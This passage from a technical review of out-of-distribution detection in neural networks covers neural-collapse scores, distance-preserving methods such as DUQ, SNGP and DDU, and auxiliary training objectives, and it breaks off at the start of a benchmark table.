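Several detectors use the geometry of neural collapse without retraining the network. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, start from NC1 and NC3. If each training vector approaches its class average, and that average lies in the direction of the class's weight row, then h − μ_G must approach a multiple of w_c. Their score is

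cos(w_c, h − μ_G) · ‖w_c‖ + α‖h‖₁

where c is the predicted class, ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the features, and α sets the weight of the second term. A low score marks the input as unusual. The second term is useful because the symmetric arrangement requires known features to spread out from the centre, while nothing pushes unknown ones outward.

This works well before collapse is complete. After 50 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944 using this score, compared with 0.913 using the maximum softmax probability. Liu and Qin found that the clusters were less pronounced in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and added the length term partly to compensate.

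*EPA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures the angle θ between a feature vector and the subspace that contains most of the variation in known features. In the three-class example, this subspace is the plane of the triangle, so θ is 0° for a vector in the plane and 90° for a vector perpendicular to it. The full score is βθ + H, where H is the entropy of the class probabilities and β puts the two terms on a similar scale. *NECO* (2023) is another detector that uses the main directions of collapsed features.

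Zhang and colleagues tested their score on three networks trained on ImageNet: two convolutional networks, RepVGG and ResNet-50d, and a Swin transformer. Across four collections of unknown inputs, the average AUROC was 0.825 for entropy alone, 0.909 for the angle alone and 0.927 for the two combined. The combined score had an FPR@95 of 32%.

*MahaVar* uses an image's distances to all the classes instead of only the nearest. In the three-class example, a truck at (1, 0) has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3 from the class averages, so their variance is 2. An object at the centre of the triangle has squared distances of 1, 1 and 1, so their variance is zero. Known images should therefore have a higher variance than unknown ones. With ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the average variance for known images was above the median variance for every unknown collection tested.

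The variance misses some unknown inputs that the nearest distance catches. If an object lies 2 units above the plane, directly over the truck average, its squared distances are 4, 7 and 7. The variance is still 2, but the nearest squared distance has risen from 0 to 4. *MahaVar* combines both quantities in its final score.

The symmetric arrangement is not always possible. For a thousand classes, it needs at least 999 feature dimensions, and the ViT-B transformer has only 768. In *MahaVar*, known and unknown images differed less in variance on this network.

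The success of these detectors shows that the geometry of known features is useful for detection. But each detector uses the network without changing it, so we can't conclude from their success that a more collapsed network would be better.

### Where the unknown inputs end up

NC1 measures the spread of known images' features, but detection also depends on where the features of unknown images lie. Suppose truck features have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and motorcycles, an unknown class, lie 2 units from the truck average. Further training reduces the trucks' standard deviation to 0.1. If the motorcycles now lie 1 unit away, they are ten standard deviations from the average and easy to detect. If they lie 0.1 units away, they are one standard deviation from it and hard to detect. The trucks' spread, and therefore their contribution to NC1, is the same in both cases.

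As clusters tighten, images that resemble a known class are more likely to end up in its cluster. The VGG17 variant with a fixed head had by far the tightest clusters. It accepted 26% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 48% for the main design. Those images are tiny pictures enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, so they look quite unlike the training photographs. But the variant accepted 96% of the images in a collection of cats and dogs, up from 76%, and the known classes included about twenty dog breeds. Some of these acceptances are correct under the narrow definition of an unknown input, because Chihuahuas and boxers appear in both the known classes and the cat and dog collection.

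Every VGG17 variant wrongly accepted at least 98% of aircraft photographs as known, however tight its clusters were. ImageNet-100 has a class for wings, which may explain this.

Unknown inputs also differ in whether their features keep a component outside the directions that separate the known classes. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the angle had an AUROC of 0.965 on textures and entropy only 0.831, so the texture features must have had a component outside these directions. On the nature photographs of iNaturalist, the two were almost equal, at 0.907 for the angle and 0.910 for entropy.

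Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked for such a component in a CIFAR-10 network. They had fine-tuned it with outlier exposure, which trains a network to give equal class probabilities to a varied set of outside images. In a three-dimensional plot, the features of house numbers lay almost entirely in the same subspace as those of known images. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Kamoi and Kobayashi, in which house numbers were revealed by directions where known images vary little. However, the two experiments used different networks. A plot also shows raw distances, so it can hide a suppressed signal that becomes clear when the distances are divided by the small spread of known images.

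Wu and colleagues then trained the network to move unknown inputs out of the class directions. With z for the feature vector of an outside image, and both z and the weight rows scaled to length 1, their additional loss is

L = (|z·w₁| + … + |z·w_C|) / C

It is zero when the vector is perpendicular to every weight row. The method also includes a term that tightens the clusters of known images, which improved detection further. On CIFAR-100, the method averaged an FPR@95 of 29.6%, about 8 percentage points lower than outlier exposure alone. Tighter clusters helped in this setting, but the network also had outside images to learn from and a loss that specified where their features should go.

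## Can the network be made to keep different inputs apart?

Other methods need no outside images. They limit how much the network can shrink the distance between any two inputs, so that an input far from the training data should also get features far from those of the training data.

### Bounds from above and below

A feature map h satisfies a bi-Lipschitz condition if there are two positive constants, L₁ and L₂, such that for every pair of inputs x and x′

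L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The upper bound makes the map smooth, because a small change in the input can change the features only a little. The smallest L₂ that satisfies the bound is the map's Lipschitz constant. The upper bound alone does not prevent feature collapse, because the constant function h(x) = c satisfies it for any L₂ and gives every input the same features. The lower bound prevents this by requiring different inputs to have different features.

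The size of L₁ also matters. In the two-variable example, the largest valid L₁ is the weight a, so the condition still holds after weight decay has made the signal from x₂ very weak.

Residual networks offer a simple way to get both bounds. They consist mostly of blocks of the form f(x) = x + g(x), where g is a short series of layers and a skip connection adds the block's input to its output. Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant α below 1. The triangle inequality gives the upper bound:

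‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖

For the lower bound, write x − x′ as the change in f minus the change in g:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ + α‖x − x′‖

Rearranging gives ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α)‖x − x′‖. The skip connection carries the whole difference between the inputs forward, and g can cancel at most a fraction α of it. With α = 1, g(x) = −x would cancel it completely.

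The bounds multiply when blocks are stacked. Twelve blocks with α = 0.5 guarantee only that distances shrink by a factor of at most 4,096 and grow by a factor of at most 130. This guarantee is weak, though real networks may preserve distances far better.

### DUQ: distance to a class centroid

Van Amersfoort and colleagues called their method DUQ, for deterministic uncertainty quantification. It replaces the classifier head with a centroid e_c for each class and measures how close the features are to it:

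K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

W_c is a trained matrix for class c, n is the number of entries in the centroid, and σ sets how quickly K_c falls with distance from the centroid. K_c is 1 at the centroid, 0.61 when the entries typically differ from the centroid's by σ, and 0.011 when they differ by 3σ. The network predicts the class with the highest K_c and treats the input as unknown if that value is low. Unlike softmax probabilities, the K_c values can all be close to zero.

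The classification loss pulls training images towards their centroids but does not control where other inputs go. DUQ therefore adds a two-sided gradient penalty:

λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ describes how the sum of the K_c values changes as each pixel changes. The two-sided penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1 and rises when it is longer or shorter. A one-sided version penalizes only gradients longer than 1, so it is zero for a constant function. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared the two on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes. The network was confident only near the training data with the two-sided penalty, but was also confident in some regions far from the data with the one-sided penalty.

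They acknowledge that they cannot fully explain this. The sum of the K_c values is a single number, so its gradient for a CIFAR-10 image is a single direction in a 3,072-dimensional space. The penalty does not affect sensitivity in directions orthogonal to that gradient, so the features could still collapse along them. The penalty may work partly by keeping training images from settling exactly on their centroids. K_c peaks at the centroid, so its gradient is zero there, and an image there incurs a penalty of λ if the other centroids are far away.

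The first experiment used FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, as known data and handwritten digits as unknown inputs. DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.843 for a softmax network and 0.861 for a deep ensemble that averaged the predictions of five separately trained networks. But DUQ reached 0.948 without the penalty, so nearly all the gain came from the new output layer.

The penalty mattered more on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as unknown inputs, where it raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927. The softmax network reached 0.906 and the ensemble of five reached 0.933. Classification accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2% with the penalty.

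Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried reversible networks, which cannot lose information about the input. These networks worked on the toy problem, but the researchers could not get both good accuracy and good detection on larger images. They concluded that reducing the number of dimensions is an important part of why such detectors work.

### SNGP: a cheaper constraint and a different output layer

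DUQ's penalty is slow to compute, raising the time for one pass through CIFAR-10 from 27 to 103 seconds. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses spectral normalization instead. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After each training step, the method estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a limit c. ReLU never increases distances, so setting c below 1 keeps the Lipschitz constant of a one-layer g below 1, as the derivation requires.

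Preserving distances in the features is not enough if the output layer doesn't use them. With a linear head, confidence depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes, and an input can be far from that boundary and also far from all the training data. The method, called SNGP, therefore replaces the head with a Gaussian process, a model that compares a new feature vector with those of the training data using the similarity

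k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

The variance of a Gaussian process's predictions is low near the training features and rises towards 1 far from them. SNGP approximates the Gaussian process with about a thousand random cosine functions of the features, so it needs only one pass through the network.

To detect unknown inputs, Liu, Lin and colleagues computed the score C / (C + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)) from the logits of every network they compared. This score ranks inputs in the same order as the energy score, so any improvement comes from different logits rather than a new formula.

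They tested each part of SNGP separately on a Wide ResNet, a residual network with more channels per layer. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), where higher is better. The chance level of AUPR depends on the mix of known and unknown images, so AUPR scores can't be compared with AUROC scores.

| Network | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
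|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

For the networks trained on CIFAR-100, neither part helped by itself, but together they improved both results. This fits the argument that a detector needs features that preserve distances and an output layer that uses those distances. SNGP took 6 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 38 for the ensemble.

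The method also worked on text. The researchers trained the language model BERT to recognize requests for 150 services and tested it on requests that matched none of them. The method raised the AUROC from 0.897 to 0.969. However, they applied spectral normalization to only one layer near the output, because they found that BERT's pretraining already preserved distances well. The experiment therefore didn't test constraining a whole network.

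### DDU: an ordinary classifier and a Gaussian density

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the special output layers were necessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalization and a few small changes to the residual blocks. After training, it fits a Gaussian with its own mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c to the features of each class. The score is the density

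q(h) = π₁ N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_C N(h; μ_C, Σ_C)

where π_c is the share of training images in class c. A low density marks the input as unknown. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this score lets the spread of the features differ between classes.

Keeping the softmax alongside the density separates uncertainty about an input's class from uncertainty about whether the input is familiar. A badly written digit may be equally likely to be a 3 or an 8 without being an unknown input. In DUQ it falls between two centroids and looks much like something unfamiliar, whereas in DDU it can have a high density but uncertain class probabilities. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, a 2022 extension of the SNGP paper, likewise treats distance from the training data and distance from the class boundary as equally important.

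The table gives AUROCs for Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, ordinary network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| Gaussian density, no spectral normalization | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

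DDU matched the ensemble with a fraction of the computation. DUQ did worse than an ordinary softmax network on all three datasets, and SNGP no longer had an advantage on house numbers. Some of the original gains may therefore have depended on the baseline or the training setup.

All three methods did best on small images. On ImageNet-O, which contains images of unknown objects chosen because classifiers confidently mistake them for known ones, DDU with a ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of only 0.594. Softmax entropy scored 0.507, which is chance level.

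### Why the guarantee does not cover these networks

The lower bound for a residual block requires a Lipschitz constant α below 1. SNGP set the limit c to 6 for its Wide ResNet, and DDU set it to 3. At these limits, 1 − α can be negative, in which case the derivation guarantees nothing. Liu, Lin and colleagues chose the higher limit because lower ones reduced accuracy in convolutional layers, where the estimate of the spectral norm is imprecise and other parts of the network can rescale the result.

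Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that a lower limit would not solve the problem. They proved that no map from a space to one with fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz. The derivation for x + g(x) assumes that input and output have the same number of dimensions, but a ResNet-18 reduces 3,072 input values to 512 features.

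At any image, there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the 512 features almost unchanged. A step of length ε in one of these directions changes the features by an amount proportional to ε². After 100 steps of length 0.01 in roughly the same direction, the image has moved a distance of about 1, while its features have changed by an amount on the order of 0.01. With 10,000 steps of length 0.0001, the image moves just as far, but the features change about a hundred times less.

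A continuous map from 3,072 to 512 dimensions must send some different inputs to the same output in every open region of the input space. It can still keep inputs apart if they lie near a set with fewer dimensions. For example, the map from (x₁, x₂) to x₁ preserves 71% of the distance between any two points on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. Natural photographs may lie near such a set, since neighbouring pixels are strongly related. Liu, Lin and colleagues note that a network can approximately preserve distances even when it greatly reduces the dimension.

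But detection works only if the unknown inputs also lie near the same set. For example, the point (1, 1000) is far from the diagonal but has the same feature as (1, 1). We cannot tell from training data on the known classes whether future unknown inputs will lie near the set.

### What spectral normalization may preserve

Smith and colleagues offered a more limited explanation for why the methods work. Residual networks shrink an image partly by keeping only every second value in each direction. This loses fine detail, such as a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, but can keep broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness. They proved that a residual block preserves differences in this coarse content between two images if g has a Lipschitz constant below 1 and coarse content dominates the difference between the images, including at the intermediate steps.

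On FashionMNIST, coarse content dominated in 86% of the input images but in only about 20% to 50% of the intermediate results. The predicted behaviour nevertheless occurred in every case tested when the limit was below 1. In networks without spectral normalization, it still occurred in at least 86% of cases in each block. Ordinary training therefore already produces most of the behaviour the constraint is meant to enforce, at least on natural images.

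Smith and colleagues also searched for failures by changing an image step by step while keeping its features nearly fixed. They found images that were far apart in pixels but had almost the same features, even when they allowed only coarse changes. Filtering out fine detail after every block prevented these coarse failures but greatly reduced accuracy.

Mukhoti and colleagues cite this work as support for the claim that spectral normalization makes a network bi-Lipschitz. The work supports that claim only for coarse content and under certain conditions, and it rules out the general claim. Coarse content may be enough to detect images of house numbers as unknown, but perhaps not images of a new animal that differs from a known one mainly in its markings.

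### Distance in pixels is not distance in meaning

Even with a perfect guarantee, the network would preserve the wrong distance for many purposes. In a CIFAR-10 picture with colour values between 0 and 1, brightening the whole picture by 0.1 moves it a distance of 5.5. Changing every value in an 8 × 8 patch by 0.3, which could alter the animal's face, moves it only 4.2. The lower bound therefore guarantees more separation for the change in brightness than for the change in the animal.

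Liu, Lin and colleagues argue that the two bounds together lead the features to preserve a meaningful distance, because the upper bound limits the response to meaningless changes in pixels and the lower bound prevents the network from ignoring meaningful ones. But the same constants apply to both kinds of change. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that spectral normalization is tied to Euclidean distance, and that a poorly chosen distance can make features too sensitive to some changes while losing useful information about others.

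Preserving a distance helps to detect unknown inputs only if they are far from the training data by that distance. The identity map, which returns the image unchanged, has L₁ = L₂ = 1 and so preserves every distance. A detector using its output would compare pixels, and a photograph of a dog can be closer in pixels to a photograph of a cat than two cat photographs are to each other.

### Do the constraints cause the gains?

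The clearest test is to train the same network with and without the constraint and compare the two using the same score. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization raised the Gaussian density's AUROC from 0.961 to 0.979 for detecting house numbers, but by only about 0.004 for both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Most of DDU's advantage over softmax entropy on these two near-OOD sets came from using a density, which doesn't require the constraint.

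The results were less consistent for networks trained on CIFAR-100. Spectral normalization left the density's AUROC for house numbers unchanged at 0.875, but raised it from 0.781 to 0.831 for TinyImageNet. Without spectral normalization, the density did worse than softmax entropy on TinyImageNet.

Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that skip connections matter more than spectral normalization, because they make features sensitive to changes in the input. They compared the Wide ResNet with VGG-16, which has no skip connections. In each CIFAR-10 test, VGG-16 detected unknown inputs less well than the Wide ResNet, and spectral normalization changed the AUROC of its density by less than 0.005. The theory predicts this lack of effect, since without skip connections the constraint supplies only an upper bound. But the two networks also differ in depth, width and accuracy, so the comparison can't isolate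 the effect of the skip connections. The 2022 SNGP paper instead stresses smooth features, which the upper bound provides.

Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the constraints in several methods, including DUQ, SNGP and DDU. They found that, for some ways of constraining the features, the strength of the constraint correlated only weakly with how well the networks detected unknown inputs.

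They also tested calibration on known classes under gradually changing conditions, such as increasingly corrupted images and simulated driving scenes. A well-calibrated score should rise as the classifier makes more mistakes. Many of the methods were poorly calibrated in these tests, even though they detected unknown inputs well. A distance-based score can respond strongly to a change that doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, or weakly to one that causes many errors.

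## Can a second training objective keep the missing information?

A second training objective gives the network another task besides classification, such as reconstructing the image, so the features must keep the information that task needs. The choice of task determines which unknown inputs a detector might recognize. A second objective is therefore more selective than a distance constraint, which keeps inputs apart regardless of how they differ.

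### Reconstructing the image

CROSR, a method by Yoshihashi and colleagues, adds a side branch to a classifier at each of several stages. Each branch compresses its stage's output into a code of 32 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the image from these codes and the network's final output. Training minimizes the sum of the cross-entropy and the reconstruction error, weighted equally. A good reconstruction requires details such as colour and background, so the codes have to record some of these details even when they are irrelevant to the class.

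The detector does not need the decoder. It appends the codes z to the logits y and measures how far the combined list lies from its average μ_c for class c:

d_c(x) = ‖[y, z] − μ_c‖

A Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, then converts this distance into a probability that the image belongs to the class. OpenMax, an older detector, does the same using only the logits.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for two networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each score is averaged over the known classes and an extra "unknown" class. The unknown images came from ImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

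| Network | Training loss | Detector uses | ImageNet, cropped | LSUN, resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Classification | Logits | 0.660 | 0.668 |
| Plain | Classification and reconstruction | Logits | 0.655 | 0.664 |
| Plain | Classification and reconstruction | Logits and codes | 0.721 | 0.749 |
| DenseNet | Classification | Logits | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| DenseNet | Classification and reconstruction | Logits | 0.729 | 0.728 |
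| DenseNet | Classification and reconstruction | Logits and codes | 0.733 | 0.731 |

In the plain network, the reconstruction loss did not improve the logits, and the whole gain came from the codes. In the DenseNet, a more accurate design, the codes added almost nothing, and most of the gain on the ImageNet pictures was already in the logits. Accuracy fell slightly in both networks, from 93.4% to 93.0% in the plain one and from 94.4% to 94.0% in the DenseNet.

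Keeping more information did not always help. Yoshihashi and colleagues also tried a plain network with side branches that did not compress their input. On the cropped ImageNet pictures, its F1 score was 0.653 when the detector used the logits alone and 0.621 when it also used the branches. They argue that outliers are harder to detect in spaces with many dimensions.

Detection also depended on the formula applied to the codes. With handwritten digits as the known data, the distance was replaced by a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the known examples. On the same codes, this raised the F1 score for random noise from 0.826 to 0.979 but lowered it for characters from other alphabets from 0.793 to 0.702.

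### Most pixels are irrelevant

A reconstruction loss gives every pixel the same weight, so it has the same weakness as a distance measured in pixels. A slight error in overall brightness can increase the loss more than an error that erases an animal's eyes, in which case training favors correcting the brightness.

In *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) object that features trained to reconstruct pixels retain background information that interferes with classification. They also argue that a single autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, may learn to reconstruct inputs that lie between the known classes.

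Many detectors use the reconstruction error as the score, assuming that the network will reconstruct unknown images badly. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) gives a counterexample. An autoencoder with no constant terms in its layers maps an all-black image to itself, so the error is zero even if the training data contained nothing similar. CROSR avoids this problem because it uses the codes instead of the error.

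Both papers reconstruct the classifier's features instead of the pixels. Huang and colleagues give each class its own autoencoder A_c and turn the reconstruction errors into class probabilities:

p(c|x) ∝ exp(−γ‖h − A_c(h)‖₁)

where γ controls how sharply the probability falls as the error grows. The features and the autoencoders learn together from the cross-entropy loss. On TinyImageNet, this method reached an AUROC of 0.823, compared with 0.589 for CROSR and 0.577 for the maximum softmax probability. But Vaze and colleagues raised the same softmax baseline to 0.827 just by training the classifier better, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from reconstruction.

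There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. If no autoencoder can reconstruct some part of the features, that part adds the same amount to every class's error and cancels out when the probabilities are computed. The loss therefore doesn't constrain that part, just as ordinary cross-entropy doesn't constrain the average logit.

Zhou trains a separate autoencoder on the penultimate-layer features of an existing classifier, so classification accuracy does not change. He reports an FPR@95 of only 0.2% with CIFAR-100 as the known data and cropped TinyImageNet pictures as unknown inputs. He justifies using these features by arguing that they contain almost everything about the image except details that are less typical of the class. A detector may need those details, and an autoencoder that receives only the features cannot recover them.

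### A density model that shares the classifier's features

Another objective asks the network to model how probable its inputs are. In OpenHybrid, the method of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, an encoder sends its features h(x) both to a classifier and to a normalizing flow. All three parts train together on the loss

L = −log p(y|x) − λ log p(h(x))

averaged over the training images, with λ = 1 and the second term divided by the number of features. An input counts as unknown if its density is lower than the lowest density of any training image, apart from an adjustable margin. Earlier hybrids placed the classifier after the flow. Zhang and colleagues connect it directly to the encoder because they believe that the flow's output is less useful for classification.

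They acknowledge that p(h(x)) is the density of the features, not of the image. This difference strongly affects what the encoder learns. In the two-variable example, where h₂ = a·x₂, the average of −log p(h₂) for a well-fitted density is ½ log(2πe·a²), which falls by log 2 whenever a halves. Cross-entropy does not depend on a, so the density term pushes the encoder to shrink a, which suppresses x₂.

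In practice, joint training did better than this suggests. Zhang and colleagues report that it worked better than fitting the flow to an encoder trained beforehand, and that the flow did not give unknown images higher densities than known ones. Finite training and the architecture may keep the features from shrinking very far. But these results are not evidence that the density term makes the encoder keep more of the image.

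### One weight between classification and density

An invertible network removes the incentive to shrink the features. Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, turn the whole image x into a vector z of the same length, from which the network can recover x exactly. Each class has a Gaussian in the space of z, with its own mean and unit variance in every direction. Leaving out a little added noise, the loss is the average of

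−log q(x) − β log q(y|x)

The first term measures how well the network models the images, and the second is the ordinary cross-entropy. The density of an image is

log q(x) = log q(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The last term accounts for how much the whole map from pixels to z stretches its input. OpenHybrid includes only the stretching done by its flow and leaves out the encoder's.

With z₂ = a·x₂, the part of the loss that depends on a is now a²/2 − log a, which is lowest at a = 1. At a = 0.0067, the value after weight decay in the earlier example, it is 4.5 higher. The density term therefore favors keeping x₂ at full strength, even though x₂ is unrelated to the label.

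The weight β is the most direct control over the balance between classification and density. Raising it favours accurate classification over an accurate density. The weight matters so much because the two terms differ greatly in scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an improvement of 0.01 bits per value in the density adds up to 31 bits, while the label of one of ten equally common classes contains only 3.3 bits. Without a large β, training a network with limited capacity would mostly improve the density and do little for classification.

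An invertible network's output z has infinite mutual information with its input x, so the bottleneck objective I(x; z) − β I(z; y) is undefined. Ardizzone and colleagues make this information finite by adding very weak noise to the image. The network then compresses by amplifying the noise relative to the image, so that z determines the original image less precisely. Their networks still keep orders of magnitude more information than a classifier trained with the usual form of the bottleneck.

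Networks trained only to model the density of each class classify much less accurately than ordinary classifiers, partly because this objective pulls an image towards the mean of its own class but does not push it away from the others. The cross-entropy term does push it away from them. At a well-chosen β, Ardizzone and colleagues report only a minor loss of accuracy and better uncertainty estimates than at either extreme of β.

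Keeping the missing information does not guarantee better detection. An invertible network can keep all the information in an image and still assign a high density to an unknown image, as Glow did with images of house numbers.

### What augmentations keep and erase

Contrastive learning uses altered copies of images instead of labels. In SimCLR, a widely used version, the network sees two altered copies of each image and has to match them among copies of many others. With s for the similarity of two feature vectors and τ for a constant, the loss for copies i and j is

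−log [ exp(s(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

where k runs over all the copies except i. The formula is a cross-entropy in which every image is its own class. Picking one image out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, compared with 3.3 for a choice among ten classes, so the features must keep more information than the labels require.

The loss does not specify which 10 bits. The network can use any cue that survives the alterations, and training discourages it from relying on whatever they change. If the alterations include random recolouring, colour is an unreliable cue, so a detector may later miss an unknown object that differs from the known ones only in colour. If two copies of a portrait always show the same face, the network can match them by the shape of the face and ignore its expression.

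Rotation prediction uses an alteration in the opposite way. The network receives each image rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and must predict the angle, so its features must preserve orientation. But predicting one of four angles needs only 2 bits of information, and a single cue, such as the position of the sky, may be enough.

Zhao and Cao (2023), in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared several such methods on CIFAR-10, using eight sets of unknown images. Neither rotation prediction nor CSI, a contrastive method that treats altered copies of an image as different from the original, improved the ranking of unknown images by much. The average AUROC was 0.787 for the maximum softmax probability, 0.781 with rotation prediction, and 0.792 with CSI. But rotation prediction had a lower FPR@95 than CSI, at 62% compared with 68%.

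### A second set of cues for the same labels

Zhao and Cao's own method is designed to capture more information about the existing labels. They argue that a classifier relies on strong cues, such as a dog's head, and neglects weaker ones, such as its body. The classifier can then make a confident prediction for an unknown object that has something like a dog's head. Their method leaves the trained classifier unchanged and trains an auxiliary network to predict the same labels from a different representation.

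If d is the first network's representation of an image and μ is the auxiliary network's output, the second representation is

c = μ − ε(Σd + (μᵀd)μ)

where Σ is a covariance matrix estimated from the first network and ε is a small constant, usually 0.001. The formula comes from averaging many random vectors around μ and giving less weight to those that resemble d. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy of predictions made from c.

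The detector averages the two networks' class probabilities and takes the largest average. Suppose the first network gives an unknown object a 98% probability of being a dog, but the auxiliary network gives "dog" only 5% and "bag" 90%. The largest average is then 51.5%, for "dog", so the object looks much less familiar than a real dog that both networks recognize.

On the same eight collections, this raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.787 to 0.819. On Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, the AUROC rose from 0.752 to 0.769. The auxiliary network alone classified known images slightly less accurately than the first network. The combination was more accurate than either, though it requires a second network.

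Part of the gain probably comes simply from combining two networks. An ensemble of five ordinary networks reached nearly the same AUROC, and replacing Σ with a random matrix lowered the AUROC by only about one percentage point. But maps of the image regions that influenced each network support Zhao and Cao's explanation. For a picture of a malamute, the first network relied on the head and the auxiliary network on the body.

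Their mathematical account is less convincing. They assume that the information in the two representations adds up to the total information about the label:

I(x; y) = I(d; y) + I(c; y)

Suppose a dog's head and its body are each enough to identify it among ten classes. A representation of the head then shares 3.3 bits with the label, as does a representation of the body or the whole image. The body cues are redundant, so they don't reduce the classification loss further, but they help check whether an object is familiar. Both sets of cues still depend on the known labels, and neither has to include properties unrelated to those labels.

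### Training with outside images

Outlier exposure also trains the network on images it should reject, drawn from an outside collection. The loss depends on whether an image is known or comes from that collection, so the features have to keep information that distinguishes the two. Of the objectives discussed here, only this one directly trains the features to separate known images from others.

Training with outside images worked very well on CIFAR-10, where Liu and colleagues reached an FPR@95 of 3%, but less well on CIFAR-100, where Wu and colleagues reported about 38% in their comparison.

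Outlier exposure has a weakness, because the network can minimize the loss by using any difference between the known and outside images. If every outside image were blurrier than the known ones, the network could learn to detect blur and learn nothing about unfamiliar objects. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement from outlier exposure as limited and sensitive to the choice of outside images. A large and varied collection reduces this problem, but an unknown class may still differ from the known ones in a way that no outside image showed.

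In theory, accuracy need not suffer, but Zhou points out that in practice, adding another objective with outside data can change a classifier's accuracy.

### Objectives without labels can miss the classes

Reconstruction and contrastive learning don't need labels, so several researchers have proposed detectors that use none. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) show in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* how these detectors can fail, a problem they call label blindness.

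Their theorem divides the input into two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The training task y₁ depends only on x₁. For portraits, x₁ might be the direction in which the head points and x₂ the expression. Suppose the features z are sufficient for the task and minimize

I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁)

Then I(x₂; z) = 0, so the features contain nothing about the expression.

The proof compares representations that are all sufficient for the task. They all contain the same amount of information about y₁, so the second term is equal for all of them and only their size can differ. Recording anything about x₂ would make a representation larger without helping with the task, so the smallest one leaves x₂ out.

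Choosing which classes are known does not help. Suppose the training set contains only happy and sad faces, and angry faces are the unknown inputs. Because expression is independent of head direction, all three groups have the same distribution of head directions and therefore the same distribution of features. Any score computed from those features has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting angry faces.

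Real properties are rarely completely independent, so Yang and colleagues also consider features that contain a little information about the classes. Fano's inequality gives a lower limit on the error rate when predicting the class from the features. With seven equally common expressions, the limit is 86% if the features contain no information about the expression, the same as guessing. With half a bit of information, it is still 51%.

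The theorem assumes that training compresses the features as far as possible, which ordinary training may not do. A detector trained without labels is therefore at risk of the failure the theorem describes, but not certain to fail.

### The adjacent benchmark

Standard benchmarks can hide this problem because the unknown images usually come from another dataset, and almost any difference between the datasets is enough to detect them. Yang and colleagues proposed a test called adjacent OOD detection. They randomly choose a quarter of the classes in one dataset as unknown and train on the rest, repeating the experiment with three different splits.

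The experiments covered seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. The table gives AUROC, then FPR@95. SimCLR and rotation prediction used a ResNet-50 trained without labels. The diffusion method hides parts of an image, fills them in with a generative model trained on known images, and compares the result with the original. CLIPN is a detector built on a model trained on images and their captions.

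| Method | Expressions | Cars | Food |
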